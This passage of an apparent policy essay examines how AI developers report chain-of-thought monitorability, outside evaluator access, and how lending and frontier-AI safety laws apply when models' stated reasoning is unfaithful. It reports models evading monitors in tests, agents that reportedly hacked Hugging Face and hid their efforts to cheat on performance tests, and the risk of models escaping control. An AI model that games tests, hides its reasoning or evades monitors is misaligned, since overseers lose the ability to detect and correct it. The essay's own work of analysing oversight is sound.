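| Value of the chain to a monitor | Chain, actions and both compared | Results with and without the chain in one set of sabotage tests | Chain, actions and both compared |

The table doesn't show which company's models are easiest to monitor. Google adjusts for chain length when it reports control, which is sensible because long chains are harder for models to control. But the adjustment would hide a problem like Astra's if a model wrote less. Anthropic's result depends on the prompt. With the most effective prompt, Mythos 5.1 had slightly more control than Mythos Preview, but *Astra is hard to monitor* reports that the order reverses with the default prompt. A company that reported only one prompt could truthfully announce either a rise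 or a fall in control, depending on which prompt it chose.

The essay also reports that Claude models used to have much more control over their chains of thought than OpenAI's models did, and that Astra now has about as much. OpenAI's "substantial decrease" is therefore relative to its own earlier models and doesn't mean Astra is less monitorable than Claude. One possible reason Claude models had more control is that Anthropic accidentally put training pressure on the chain of thought, which the essay attributes to Anthropic's risk report.

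Google wrote that Gemini 4 Argon's chain of thought remains "legible, informative, and free of spontaneous obfuscation". The word "spontaneous" leaves open what the model does when someone instructs it to hide its reasoning. The description also doesn't cover whether the chain of thought is faithful, and Google's safety reports don't regularly include results that readers could use to judge this.

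### The three-company audit

Davies and Bearman checked how fully each company reports their five indicators, using these documents and the companies' research from the past year. All three companies fully disclose uplift, the difference the chain makes to a monitor, but only partly disclose the other four: access and architecture, naturalness, faithfulness, and detection. A "partial" mark typically means that the company covers a single subject or method, reports the result in a research paper instead of a system card, or gives summaries instead of raw data.

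Davies and Bearman conclude that reporting all five indicators is feasible because at least one company has reported each. Their marks support a weaker conclusion because, for four of the five indicators, no company made a full disclosure. The audit shows that companies can start disclosing each of these four, but it doesn't show that any company could easily deliver all five.

Some of the marks are debatable. Anthropic gets full marks for uplift, but the comparison Davies and Bearman describe comes from one set of tests. Google gets a partial mark for naturalness, although Davies and Bearman write that its legibility score matches the measure they propose. These details would matter if a regulator turned the audit into a ranking, but they matter less for its main finding, that the companies define and test the same properties so differently that their figures aren't comparable.

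The audit can show whether a company reports a number, but not whether the number is right. Davies and Bearman therefore recommend that people with deeper access, such as evaluators who work inside the companies, repeat the audit.

### What outsiders could check about Astra

AISI and Apollo each tested Astra before its release, with limits that OpenAI's card sets out.

AISI confirmed that the model has more control over its chain of thought and can do more without one. It read the raw reasoning and found it generally understandable, but more compressed than Sol's and with more phrases of unclear meaning. AISI did not have time to finish testing Astra as an agent. It did not directly test whether the model evades monitors, and it makes no claim about the model's overall monitorability. The "substantial decrease" is therefore OpenAI's own finding, and AISI's results support part of the explanation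 for it.

AISI also found that up to 80% of the reasoning summaries were missing on long simulated hacking tasks. It planned to use those summaries for monitoring during its own evaluations, and warns that the gaps could undermine such monitoring if they persist in the released product. Anyone who buys access to Astra, such as a company building an agent on it, could have the same problem.

Apollo had three days with a near-final version and could see the chain of thought on two of those days. It had no access to Sol's chains of thought, so it compared Astra with the older GPT-5.5. An outsider who can read only the new model's chains can describe them but can't confirm a decline. A developer that reports a change should therefore give evaluators the raw chains of both models.

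### Evaluators inside the companies

Longer access became more common during 2026, mostly through METR, the nonprofit evaluator. In an early example, METR (2026) published a review in March of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic gave METR an unredacted copy, and the review discusses what the company left out of the public version. This gives the public some assurance about the redactions without revealing the redacted material.

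METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* extended this approach to four companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought. The report disclosed only non-public information that the companies had approved. METR says it removed nothing else important to its conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise.

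In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff would have much the same access as its own employees. OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire. Google's offer is more conditional. According to Davies and Bearman, the company may share raw chains of thought to help outsiders establish the limits of a model's hidden abilities, if sharing them is proportionate to a specific purpose.

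| Arrangement | What the evaluators can see | Who controls what they publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR's report on four companies | The most capable internal models, with raw chains | METR published it; the companies approved any non-public information in it |
| Anthropic and METR | Much of what an employee can see | Anthropic can't veto a report but can require narrow redactions |
| OpenAI and four assessors | What each agreement covers | Assessors publish independently; OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay |
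| Google's offer | Possibly raw chains, for a specific purpose | The offer concerns access, not publication |

Anthropic's terms with METR look the strongest, but its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish. Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners regulators place inside banks. The comparison fits their access but overstates their authority, because a bank examiner works for a regulator with legal powers, while METR is a nonprofit working under an agreement with the company it examines.

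OpenAI's right to request a delay could make a report less useful. Anthropic published cards for three sets of new models between 1 and 28 September. At that pace, a report held back for a month might describe a model that most customers had already stopped using. A company could address this by committing to a maximum delay and letting the assessor say publicly that a report is on hold.

Architectural details, which companies guard closely, are the most likely to be redacted. Anthropic says it would "generally seek" to share them with outside evaluators when they are highly relevant to a risk, but warns of inadvertent leaks. Even so, an assessor inside OpenAI could check Pachocki's claim about depth and report only whether it is true. That would settle the part of the Astra dispute that outsiders have been least able to check.

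Access to a company's systems also doesn't guarantee that anyone will run a particular test. OpenAI's assessors work within agreed scopes, and a scope limited to sabotage might not cover whether the summaries shown to customers omit what influenced an answer. The companies could publish each scope so that readers know which claims an outsider has examined.

METR also does a large share of this work. It wrote the four-company report, has staff inside Anthropic and is one of OpenAI's four assessors. It has been willing to report problems, and Davies and Bearman cite its October test of OpenAI's internal monitoring as evidence that monitors can miss some of the traffic. But if METR overlooked something or lost its access, few other organisations could notice what it had missed at more than one company.

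## Laws on explaining decisions and on misleading users

In both the EU and the United States, a lender that refuses a loan often has a legal duty to tell the applicant why. A lender that uses a language model can break the law by passing on the model's stated reasoning as its answer if that reasoning doesn't include what caused the refusal.

### A refusal with the wrong reason

A lender might use a model to decide loan applications. The model might reject one applicant with the reason "income too low", then approve the application when the lender runs it again with only the postcode changed.

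Models can answer the same question differently from run to run, so a single reversal is weak evidence. Suppose the lender runs each version 100 times and adds a third, which keeps the postcode but raises the income to the average for approved applicants. The table shows two results it might get.

| Version of the application | Refusals if income hardly matters | Refusals if income and postcode both matter |
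|---|---|---|
| As submitted | 94 | 94 |
| Different postcode | 8 | 8 |
| Higher income | 91 | 12 |

If income hardly affects the decision, the stated reason is false, and the applicant could spend months trying to earn more without improving their chances. If income and postcode both affect it, the stated reason is true but incomplete. The applicant can't tell from the words "income too low" which is the case, or that the postcode was a factor at all.

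Experiments with real applications have found similar effects. In *Hidden in the Reasons*, Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) took 8,373 mortgage applications that US lenders had refused, all from areas with large Black, Hispanic or Asian populations. They gave each application to four small open-weight models twice, first with the real neighbourhood details and then with those of a mostly White area with similar incomes in the same city region, leaving the applicant's finances unchanged. Three of the four models refused the original applications significantly more often. The largest gap was for Hispanic areas in New York, where Llama 3.1 8B refused 54.7% of the original applications and 34.0% of the altered ones.

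The neighbourhood also affected the stated reasons. When a model refused both versions, it usually gave more reasons for the original. Even Mistral 7B did this, though its refusal rates barely differed between versions. Instructions to ignore the neighbourhood didn't reliably help. However, the models had to choose from nine standard codes, none of which names the neighbourhood; the closest was "other". The study therefore can't show whether they would have named it given a free choice. Because the models answered in a fixed two-line format, their reasons were self-explanations, not chains of thought.

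The next table shows how the main rules apply to the lender's notice.

| Rule | Applies from | What it requires | Would "income too low" breach it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | 25 May 2018 | A true account of how the decision came about, in a usable form | Very probably |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | 2 August 2026 on its face; arguably 2 December 2027 | A usable account of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision | Probably if the reason is false; less clear if it is incomplete |
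| EU AI Act, Article 13 | 2 December 2027 for credit | A description of the system, for deployers | Not by itself |
| US credit rules (Regulation B) | Already in force; the 2026 changes leave this duty alone | The true principal reasons, but not how they worked | Yes, if the postcode was a principal reason |
| US and EU consumer protection law | Already in force | No misleading claims | Possibly; it depends on what the lender claimed |

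### The GDPR and the Dun & Bradstreet ruling

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) settled what this means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor credit risk. Yet the information Dun & Bradstreet later gave her indicated that her credit standing was very good.

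The Court held that she had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. If the actual profiling differed from what Dun & Bradstreet had told her, the company had to explain how the actual result came about. The lender's applicant is in much the same position, having received a text that cites one factor when the decision depended on another.

The explanation must also be concise and intelligible, so a complex formula or a detailed description of every step isn't enough. The person must be able to understand which of their personal data went into the decision, even if the system is complex. The Court added that a national court could accept an explanation of how far different data would have changed the result.

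That is settled law, but the ruling concerned a conventional credit score, so applying it to a language model takes some argument. The explanation "Income too low" very probably fails, because it leaves out personal data that decided the outcome. Handing over the raw chain of thought probably wouldn't help, since even a faithful chain of several thousand words resembles the step-by-step description that the Court rejected. The result of the postcode test comes much closer to what the Court had in mind: "With the same income and a different postcode, we would probably have approved your application." It is less clear how much influence a factor needs before the lender has to mention it.

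A lender can't refuse to explain a decision merely because the model is a trade secret. It has to give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the applicant may see. Several developers withhold the raw chain of thought from their customers, but that doesn't excuse a refusal either, because the lender can run the postcode test without it.

The ruling is less useful to an applicant who suspects that an explanation is false. An expert appointed by the Austrian court wanted Dun & Bradstreet to hand over its formula, the value it gave each factor, and a list of scores for comparison. The CJEU didn't adopt these demands. An applicant therefore has a right to a true explanation but may need an authority or a court to check it.

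The European Commission proposed separate amendments to the GDPR in November 2025, so anyone drafting an explanation should check the current text.

### Articles 86 and 13 of the EU AI Act

Article 86 applies when a deployer uses certain high-risk AI systems to make a decision that significantly affects someone. Systems used to assess people's creditworthiness count as high-risk, as the industry body Leaseurope notes. According to the European Commission's *Article 86*, a person who believes the decision harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights can ask the deployer to explain the AI system's role and "the main elements of the decision taken".

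Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide this right. The European consumer organisation BEUC (2026) concludes in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* that Article 86 never applies where the GDPR's right does. It therefore mainly covers decisions in which a person plays a real part, because the GDPR's right is aimed at fully automated ones. According to an article from the research programme AlgoSoc, this will probably limit Article 86's practical impact.

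BEUC also argues that the Dun & Bradstreet ruling should determine what Article 86 requires, since both provisions use the word "meaningful". BEUC campaigned for the right, and its argument is reasonable, but it isn't settled law. The wording of Article 86 is less demanding than "actually applied". An explanation that names a factor with no influence could hardly be meaningful, so a false reason would probably breach the article even on a narrow reading. An incomplete reason is harder to judge, because the lender could argue that income was a main element too.

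The starting date of Article 86 is also uncertain. The AI Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. An amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), had come into force a week earlier. It postponed the main rules on high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for credit and the other uses listed in Annex III of the Act. It doesn't postpone Article 86, which is in a different chapter.

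On a literal reading, Article 86 already applies. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk are among those postponed. Article 111, which was also amended, supports the later date too. It exempts high-risk systems that were on the market before the postponed rules apply, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems meant for public authorities have a separate deadline. If that exemption extends to Article 86, a private lender that started using a tool in 2026 and never significantly changed its design might never have to comply with the article. A cautious lender would prepare explanations now, since the GDPR already requires most of the same work for automated refusals.

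Article 13 requires the provider of a high-risk system to give deployers instructions that let them interpret the system's output and use it properly. Where applicable, the instructions must cover the system's ability to provide information relevant to explaining its output. For credit systems, this duty starts on 2 December 2027.

One unfaithful chain of thought wouldn't breach Article 13, because the duty is to describe the system, not to explain a decision. But the provider's instructions might breach it if the provider knew from its own tests that the model's reasoning often omits the postcode, and still told lenders to copy that reasoning into their refusal letters. It would be hard to argue that those instructions helped lenders use the output properly.

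A lender that builds a credit tool on a general-purpose model may itself count as the provider and have to write the instructions. It would get little help from the model developers' API guides, which don't warn that a model's stated reasoning may be unfaithful.

### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

The United States has no general right to an explanation, but its credit rules are the most specific of those discussed here. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) and the regulation that implements it, Regulation B, require lenders to give specific reasons for a refusal or to tell applicants that they can ask for them. Saying that the applicant didn't meet the lender's internal standards, or didn't reach a qualifying score, isn't enough, according to the rule quoted in America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*

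The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, says that the reasons a lender gives must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender that uses a credit scoring system may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason, even if the applicant wouldn't see how it relates to creditworthiness. But the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It can simply list "length of residence", so it should be able to list "postcode" in the same way.

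The US rule therefore requires less than full faithfulness. But if the postcode was a principal reason, giving only "income too low" breaches the rule, even if income also mattered.

It is less clear how a lender should decide which reasons were the principal ones. The commentary describes two acceptable methods for scoring systems and allows any other that gives substantially similar results. Both methods look for the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below average. One uses the average for applicants who only just passed, the other the average for all applicants. These invented scores show how the methods can disagree:

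| | Income | Location |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant's points | 20 | 10 |
| Average for those who just passed | 32 | 30 |
| Shortfall | 12 | **20** |
| Average for all applicants | 45 | 32 |
| Shortfall | **25** | 22 |

One method ranks location first, and the other ranks income first. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) reports a similar change with real credit records, where the use of revolving credit, such as credit cards, became the leading reason when the comparison group changed to passing applicants with more similar histories of late payment. A lender that gives only one reason could therefore choose whichever method keeps the postcode out of the letter. The ban on leaving out a principal reason should prevent this, since both shortfalls are large. The lender can also list both reasons, as the commentary discourages only lists of more than four.

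Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, show that common tests can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. One test checks whether the stated factors alone are enough to produce the result, and another checks whether removing them changes it. If the refusal depended on both income and postcode, income would fail the first test and pass the second, but if income hardly mattered, it would fail both. A lender whose stated reason is false therefore cannot use the disagreement between tests as a defence.

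A language model doesn't assign points to each factor, so neither of the commentary's methods applies to it directly. The lender would have to measure each factor's effect by changing it, as in the postcode test. It could use the chain of thought instead only after showing that the reasons in it are substantially the same as those found by measurement, and the cue tests suggest that they often wouldn't be.

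CFPB (2022) stated that lenders must give specific and accurate reasons even when they rely on complex algorithms. A second circular, CFPB (2023), dealt with lenders that tick reasons on a sample form when those aren't the real reasons. The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025 (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*). The survey *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that the legal duty remained, and the commentary still requires accuracy, so the withdrawal does not exempt lenders that use AI.

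The CFPB also amended Regulation B in 2026, with effect from 21 July. Financial Services Perspectives (2026) lists three main areas of change, and the duty to give reasons isn't among them. One change still matters for the postcode, which can stand in for race. According to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, the amendments eliminate "disparate impact", under which a lender could be liable for a neutral rule that disadvantaged a protected group, even if the lender didn't intend it. The law firm Steptoe notes that many states still recognise such claims, and that Massachusetts reached a settlement with a student lender partly over the lender's AI models.

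The duty to state the reason doesn't depend on whether the reason was lawful. Even if federal law lets the lender use the postcode, the lender has to tell the applicant that it did.

States can add their own duties. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, Colorado's SB 26-189 requires explanations of consequential decisions and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

### When an employee makes the final decision

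Many lenders will have an employee approve the model's recommendation, which can change the rules that apply. The GDPR's right is aimed at decisions based solely on automated processing, but the employee's approval may not be enough to avoid it. In the 2023 SCHUFA case, as the law firm Arthur Cox explains, the CJEU held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision when a third party "draws strongly" on the score. SCHUFA was a separate company that supplied scores to lenders, so it is not settled whether the ruling extends to a lender's own model. The argument that it does is strong if employees almost always follow the model.

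Suppose an employee reads "income too low", finds it convincing and refuses the loan. The employee refused because of the applicant's income, but the model wrote those words only because of the postcode. The postcode affected the decision through the model's text, much as the professor's opinion did in Zaman and Srivastava's tests.

The US commentary has separate rules for human judgement and for systems that combine it with scoring. When a person decides, the reasons must relate to what that person reviewed, so "income too low" could be accurate. In a combined system, the reasons must come from the part that the applicant failed, or from both parts if the score was borderline and a person then decided. If the model counts as part of the system, the lender has to disclose the postcode.

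The commentary doesn't mention models that write arguments for employees to read. The better interpretation seems to be that the model is part of the system, because otherwise a lender could hide any factor by having a model turn it into a paragraph about something else. Article 86 of the AI Act leaves a similar question open, since "the main elements of the decision" could mean only the employee's reasons or also the model's.

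### Whether "Thinking" is a misleading label

Consumer protection law applies to what companies claim, even when no law requires them to explain anything. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) treats a claim as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. Companies must also have a reasonable basis for objective claims before making them. The FTC has no authority over banks, but bank regulators enforce similar rules. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive prohibits practices that are likely to deceive the average consumer and to affect a decision such as whether to buy or use a product. Even a factually correct statement can be misleading under the directive. Neither law requires proof that the company meant to deceive.

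"Our AI explains its decisions" is the riskiest common claim. It is an objective claim, and no current test shows that a model's stated reasoning gives all the important causes of its answers. A lender that had run the postcode test would also know the claim was false for at least one applicant. People plan their next application around the reasons they get, so the claim matters to their choices.

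The case against a heading like "Thinking" is weaker, because a company could say that this is the usual name for the feature and that nobody takes it literally. The company has a worse defense if the heading appears above a summary that another model wrote.

The experiments on users support part of the case against the label. In Palod and colleagues' study, arguments written after the fact misled many participants about how the AI had reached its answer, but the study didn't test whether a heading contributes to this. A regulator would also want evidence that the label affects whether people choose or rely on a product. Cox and colleagues' comparison of a "thinking" pane with no pane provides only suggestive evidence of that.

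Italy's competition authority, the AGCM, investigated DeepSeek, Mistral and NOVA AI over how they warned users about hallucinations, the false statements that models present as fact. It alleged that Mistral breached three articles of the Italian Consumer Code, according to ADVANT Nctm's *Generative AI and "hallucinations"* (2026). The trade publication PPC Land reports that the authority treated the choice to use a chatbot as a commercial decision even when the chatbot is free. This would matter for any case about labels, because many people who see a "Thinking" panel pay nothing.

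The companies promised permanent warnings in Italian below the chat window and clearer information before people sign up (AGCM, 2026). The lawyers' network GALA reports that the authority closed the DeepSeek case by accepting the company's commitments. This outcome doesn't establish that the company broke the law, so it is a weaker precedent than a judgment.

NOVA AI made the promise most relevant to stated reasoning. It agreed to make clear that it only gives access to several chatbots and doesn't combine or process their answers. This warning corrects a possible misunderstanding about how the product works, while the others concern whether answers are right. A complaint about the "Thinking" label would also concern a possible misunderstanding about how a product works.

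The Italian cases, as the authority describes them, didn't decide whether labels such as "Thinking" or "Reasoning" mislead users. A court or regulator elsewhere may have ruled on this, so a company should check in each country where it sells the product. Changing the heading to "AI-written summary of the model's working" would remove most of the risk from the label, but it wouldn't make "income too low" a lawful reason for refusing the loan.

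## Laws on safety reports by frontier developers

Some laws require developers of the most capable AI models to report on the risk of disasters, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. Developers look for that kind of behaviour partly by reading chains of thought, so it seems they should have to report a fall in monitorability. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice comes close to requiring this. The reporting duties in California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act don't mention chains of thought, so whether developers must report it in those states depends on broader duties.

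### Who has to report, and what

The EU AI Act puts extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which it presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. The encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists four duties for these providers under Article 55, none of which explicitly concerns stated reasoning: evaluating the model, assessing and mitigating its systemic risks, reporting serious incidents and keeping the model secure.

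The Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) details how developers can comply with the EU AI Act. A developer can follow the Code or show compliance in another way, according to the *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025).

The table's entries for California and New York come from the statutory text in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025) and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. Much of New York's wording is identical to California's.

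| | EU AI Act and Code | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies from | 2 August 2025; enforcement from 2 August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Who reports | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | Same thresholds, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York |
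| Main documents | Risk framework; report on each model | Risk framework; report on each model; summaries of risks from internal use | Same as California, plus a statement of ownership and contacts |
| Who receives them | The EU's AI Office; the public gets a summary where necessary | The public; the Office of Emergency Services gets internal-use summaries and incident reports | The public; an office in the Department of Financial Services gets internal-use summaries and incident reports |
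| Deadline for a new model | By release; updates at least every six months for the most capable models, with exceptions | By release | By release |
| Deadline for incidents | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Redactions allowed | To the AI Office, only what national security law requires; the public summary can omit sensitive commercial information | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security, with a justification | Same as California |
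| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaching the Act | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Mentions chains of thought | Yes, in the Code | No | Not in its reporting duties |

In both states, the fines apply only to developers above the revenue threshold. A smaller frontier developer that misled the public about catastrophic risk would break SB 53 but face no fine under it.

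New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to Pozza, Scott and White (2026). MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that the final version omits the third-party audits and whistleblower protections in earlier drafts. A bank or hospital that builds a tool on someone else's model does not have to submit any of the reports the act requires, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) makes clear.

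### What the EU Code says about chains of thought

Measure 7.5 of the Code, the most relevant provision, requires a developer's report on a model to include what the AI Office needs to know about material changes in the "systemic risk landscape". One example is information about how well mitigations work, such as "if the model's chain-of-thought is less legible by humans".

Legibility alone wouldn't cover most of what OpenAI reported about GPT-6 Astra. The model's chain of thought about sunlight on a wooden desk, for example, was legible but no use to a monitor. But legibility is only one example of a broader category, information about whether mitigations work, and a developer that relies on a chain-of-thought monitor can hardly leave out a large fall in what the monitor catches. The Code also requires signatories to interpret its measures in light of their purpose of assessing and mitigating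 systemic risks. A developer that doesn't use chains of thought as a safeguard has a better argument for omitting such a fall.

Several other measures also bear on stated reasoning:

- **Measure 1.3** requires a developer to reassess its risk framework if it has reason to think the framework is no longer adequate. One example is that mitigations "have become or are likely to become materially less effective".
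- **Measure 3.5** requires developers to give enough independent evaluators free access to their most capable released models, including the chains of thought "if available". It makes an exception for models that are as safe as an established reference model. A developer can delay publication of an evaluator's findings by at most 30 business days, except in exceptional cases.
- **Measure 5.1** lists possible mitigations. One is to remove training data that might cause "unfaithful chain-of-thought traces", and another is to develop techniques that make a model's reasoning more transparent.
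- **Measure 7.3** requires developers to describe the limitations of their safety mitigations. Its example is training on bad behaviour in a way that makes later bad behaviour harder to identify. That closely matches what can happen when a developer penalises suspicious passages in the chain of thought.

The Code also requires the report on a model to describe its architecture in general terms and explain how it differs from that of the company's earlier models. Measure 7.5 gives novel architectures that materially improve efficiency as another example of what to report. If Astra does use recurrent depth, and the technique saves as much computing power as Kahn reported, its architecture would probably qualify.

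The AI Office can also ask for a detailed description of a model's architecture, which developers must keep for at least ten years after release. It could therefore check OpenAI's claim about Astra's depth, although confidentiality rules might prevent it from publishing the details.

A developer acting in good faith may send its full report up to 15 business days late. It must still send an interim version without delay, with the information required by Measure 7.5. The AI Office would therefore learn of a fall in monitorability around the time of release, even if the full test results came later.

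The public might not learn the detection rate of a developer's monitor. The Code requires developers to publish a summary only as far as one is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks. The summary must include a high-level description of the safety mitigations, but a developer could describe its monitor without giving the detection rate.

These measures apply to developers that choose to follow the Code. Other developers still have to assess and mitigate systemic risks under the Act, but they could dispute whether this includes reporting on chains of thought. Following the Code doesn't conclusively prove compliance with the Act.

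### The closest clauses in California and New York

SB 53 doesn't mention chains of thought, reasoning traces or model architecture. Neither do the RAISE Act's definitions, transparency requirements or reporting duties. Both laws do contain the same two clauses about models that evade oversight.

A large developer's framework must cover the risks from the developer's use of its own models, "including risks resulting from a frontier model circumventing oversight mechanisms". If the developer's main oversight mechanism is a monitor that reads chains of thought, the developer would find it hard to write this part honestly without discussing how well the monitor works.

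The developer must also send the state a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. If the developer hasn't assessed how lower monitorability affects that risk, the summary won't cover it. Both laws exempt these reports from public-records requests.

Under the other clause, a model deceiving its developer to "subvert the controls or monitoring" is a critical safety incident if the deception shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception in an evaluation designed to elicit it doesn't count. Astra's evasion of monitors in tests that pushed it to evade them is therefore not reportable.

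The exception covers only tests designed to elicit deception. According to Blumenthal, the OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face coordinated to avoid detection while looking for ways to cheat on performance tests. If those tests weren't designed to elicit deception, the exception wouldn't apply, though the state would still have to decide whether the behaviour showed a materially increased catastrophic risk.

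Neither law treats a fall in monitorability as an incident in itself. Such a fall could reduce the number of incidents reported, because developers have to report only those they discover. California's Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymised information about incidents every year from January 2027. Readers should be careful about treating a drop in reported incidents as good news, since monitors could also be missing more of them.

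### Whether general duties cover a fall in monitorability

In the earlier invented example, a developer's monitor caught 85% of harmful runs by one model and 78% by the next. In this version of the example, the models in those harmful runs were trying to escape the company's control.

Both states define a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve particular conduct, such as evading the developer's control. A weaker monitor makes a catastrophic risk harder to manage, though it isn't one itself under this definition.

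When the developer releases the new model, it must publish summaries of the risk assessments it did under its own framework, including the results. If the framework lists the monitor as a safeguard and commits the developer to testing it before each release, an honest summary should reflect the fall, though the developer might still write only that monitoring "remained adequate". If the framework doesn't mention the monitor, the developer can probably leave out the fall.

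Both states can fine a large developer for failing to follow its own framework, and a framework with a specific number would be much easier to enforce. For example, OpenAI's framework has a limit on further declines in monitoring but doesn't specify it. If the framework gave a figure, California's attorney general could enforce that limit. OpenAI could later change the figure, but it would have to publish the change and a justification within 30 days.

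Both laws also ban materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how a developer manages it. This ban applies whatever the framework contains, but does not create a duty to disclose. The table gives my best reading of how the ban would apply to the invented developer.

| What the developer publishes | Does it breach the ban? |
|---|---|
| Nothing about monitoring | Probably not, unless the omission makes another statement misleading |
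| "We monitor the model's reasoning for attempts to escape our control." | Probably not; it is true and makes no claim about results |
| "Detection from the model's actions alone rose from 60% to 70%." | Possibly; it is true, but suggests that monitoring improved when the full monitor caught less |
| "Our monitoring works as well as it did for the last model." | Probably, unless the developer had good reason to believe it |

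Both laws exempt statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. With only 100 harmful runs from each model, the fall from 85% to 78% could be chance, so the developer would have some defence for the last statement. That defence would be weaker if the developer also knew that the benefit of adding the chain had fallen from 25 points to 8. A developer that had never run the comparison might find it easier to argue that it acted in good faith.

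An employee who knew that such a statement was false could report it to California's attorney general. SB 53 prohibits retaliation against staff responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger. An employee who knew only that the company had not disclosed a fall would be less clearly protected.

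None of these state duties covers ordinary failures of the reasoning that users see. For example, a company could exaggerate how well its reasoning summaries explain medical answers without making a claim about catastrophic risk. Consumer law might apply to the exaggeration, but SB 53 and the RAISE Act wouldn't.

### How the laws apply to GPT-6 Astra

When OpenAI released Astra in September 2026, SB 53 was in force but the RAISE Act wasn't. SB 53 probably didn't require OpenAI to publish the "substantial decrease" in monitorability, unless OpenAI's framework committed the company to reporting such results. Publishing only the good results would have been riskier, because OpenAI's comparison of how often its monitor flagged Astra and Sol would have been misleading without the disclosure that Astra's chains of thought had become less informative. But the attorney general would still have had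 to show that the comparison was a statement about catastrophic risk, not just about the model's behavior on coding tasks.

OpenAI signed the EU Code in 2025. Under the Code, the decrease probably belonged in its report to the AI Office whether or not OpenAI told the public.

### The White House Accord

The main federal commitments in the United States are voluntary. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI. Some reports list Elon Musk's xAI instead of SpaceX.

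*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of oversight. Each company should have internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, an internal team that checks those controls, an outside auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work, and an independent board committee that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

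The accord itself set no dates, but the companies agreed on some in December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| By | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own safety monitoring team; engage an outside auditor; publish a dated plan for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards for the controls; try to have independent board members check compliance |

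These deadlines are for setting up oversight, and Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could meet all five deadlines without telling anyone outside the company how well its monitors perform.

The published descriptions of the accord don't mention chains of thought, but the White House said the controls should "monitor the alignment of models around critical areas", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Reading chains of thought is an obvious way to do this. A company could therefore include a minimum detection rate for its chain-of-thought monitor in its January standards, and its auditor could test whether the monitor meets it. An auditor who only checked that a monitor existed would miss the problem OpenAI reported with Astra.

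The quality of the audits will therefore matter a great deal. Avani Desai of Schellman asks who will audit the auditors, and in *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026) calls the gap a "giant loophole". Schellman sells AI assurance services, so Desai has a commercial interest in stricter requirements for auditors, but the question is still fair.

The accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Mascellino reports that Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. The accord could still have an indirect legal effect in California, where SB 53 prohibits companies from making misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk. A company that falsely announced that an auditor had found its controls against cyberattacks effective would probably violate that prohibition.

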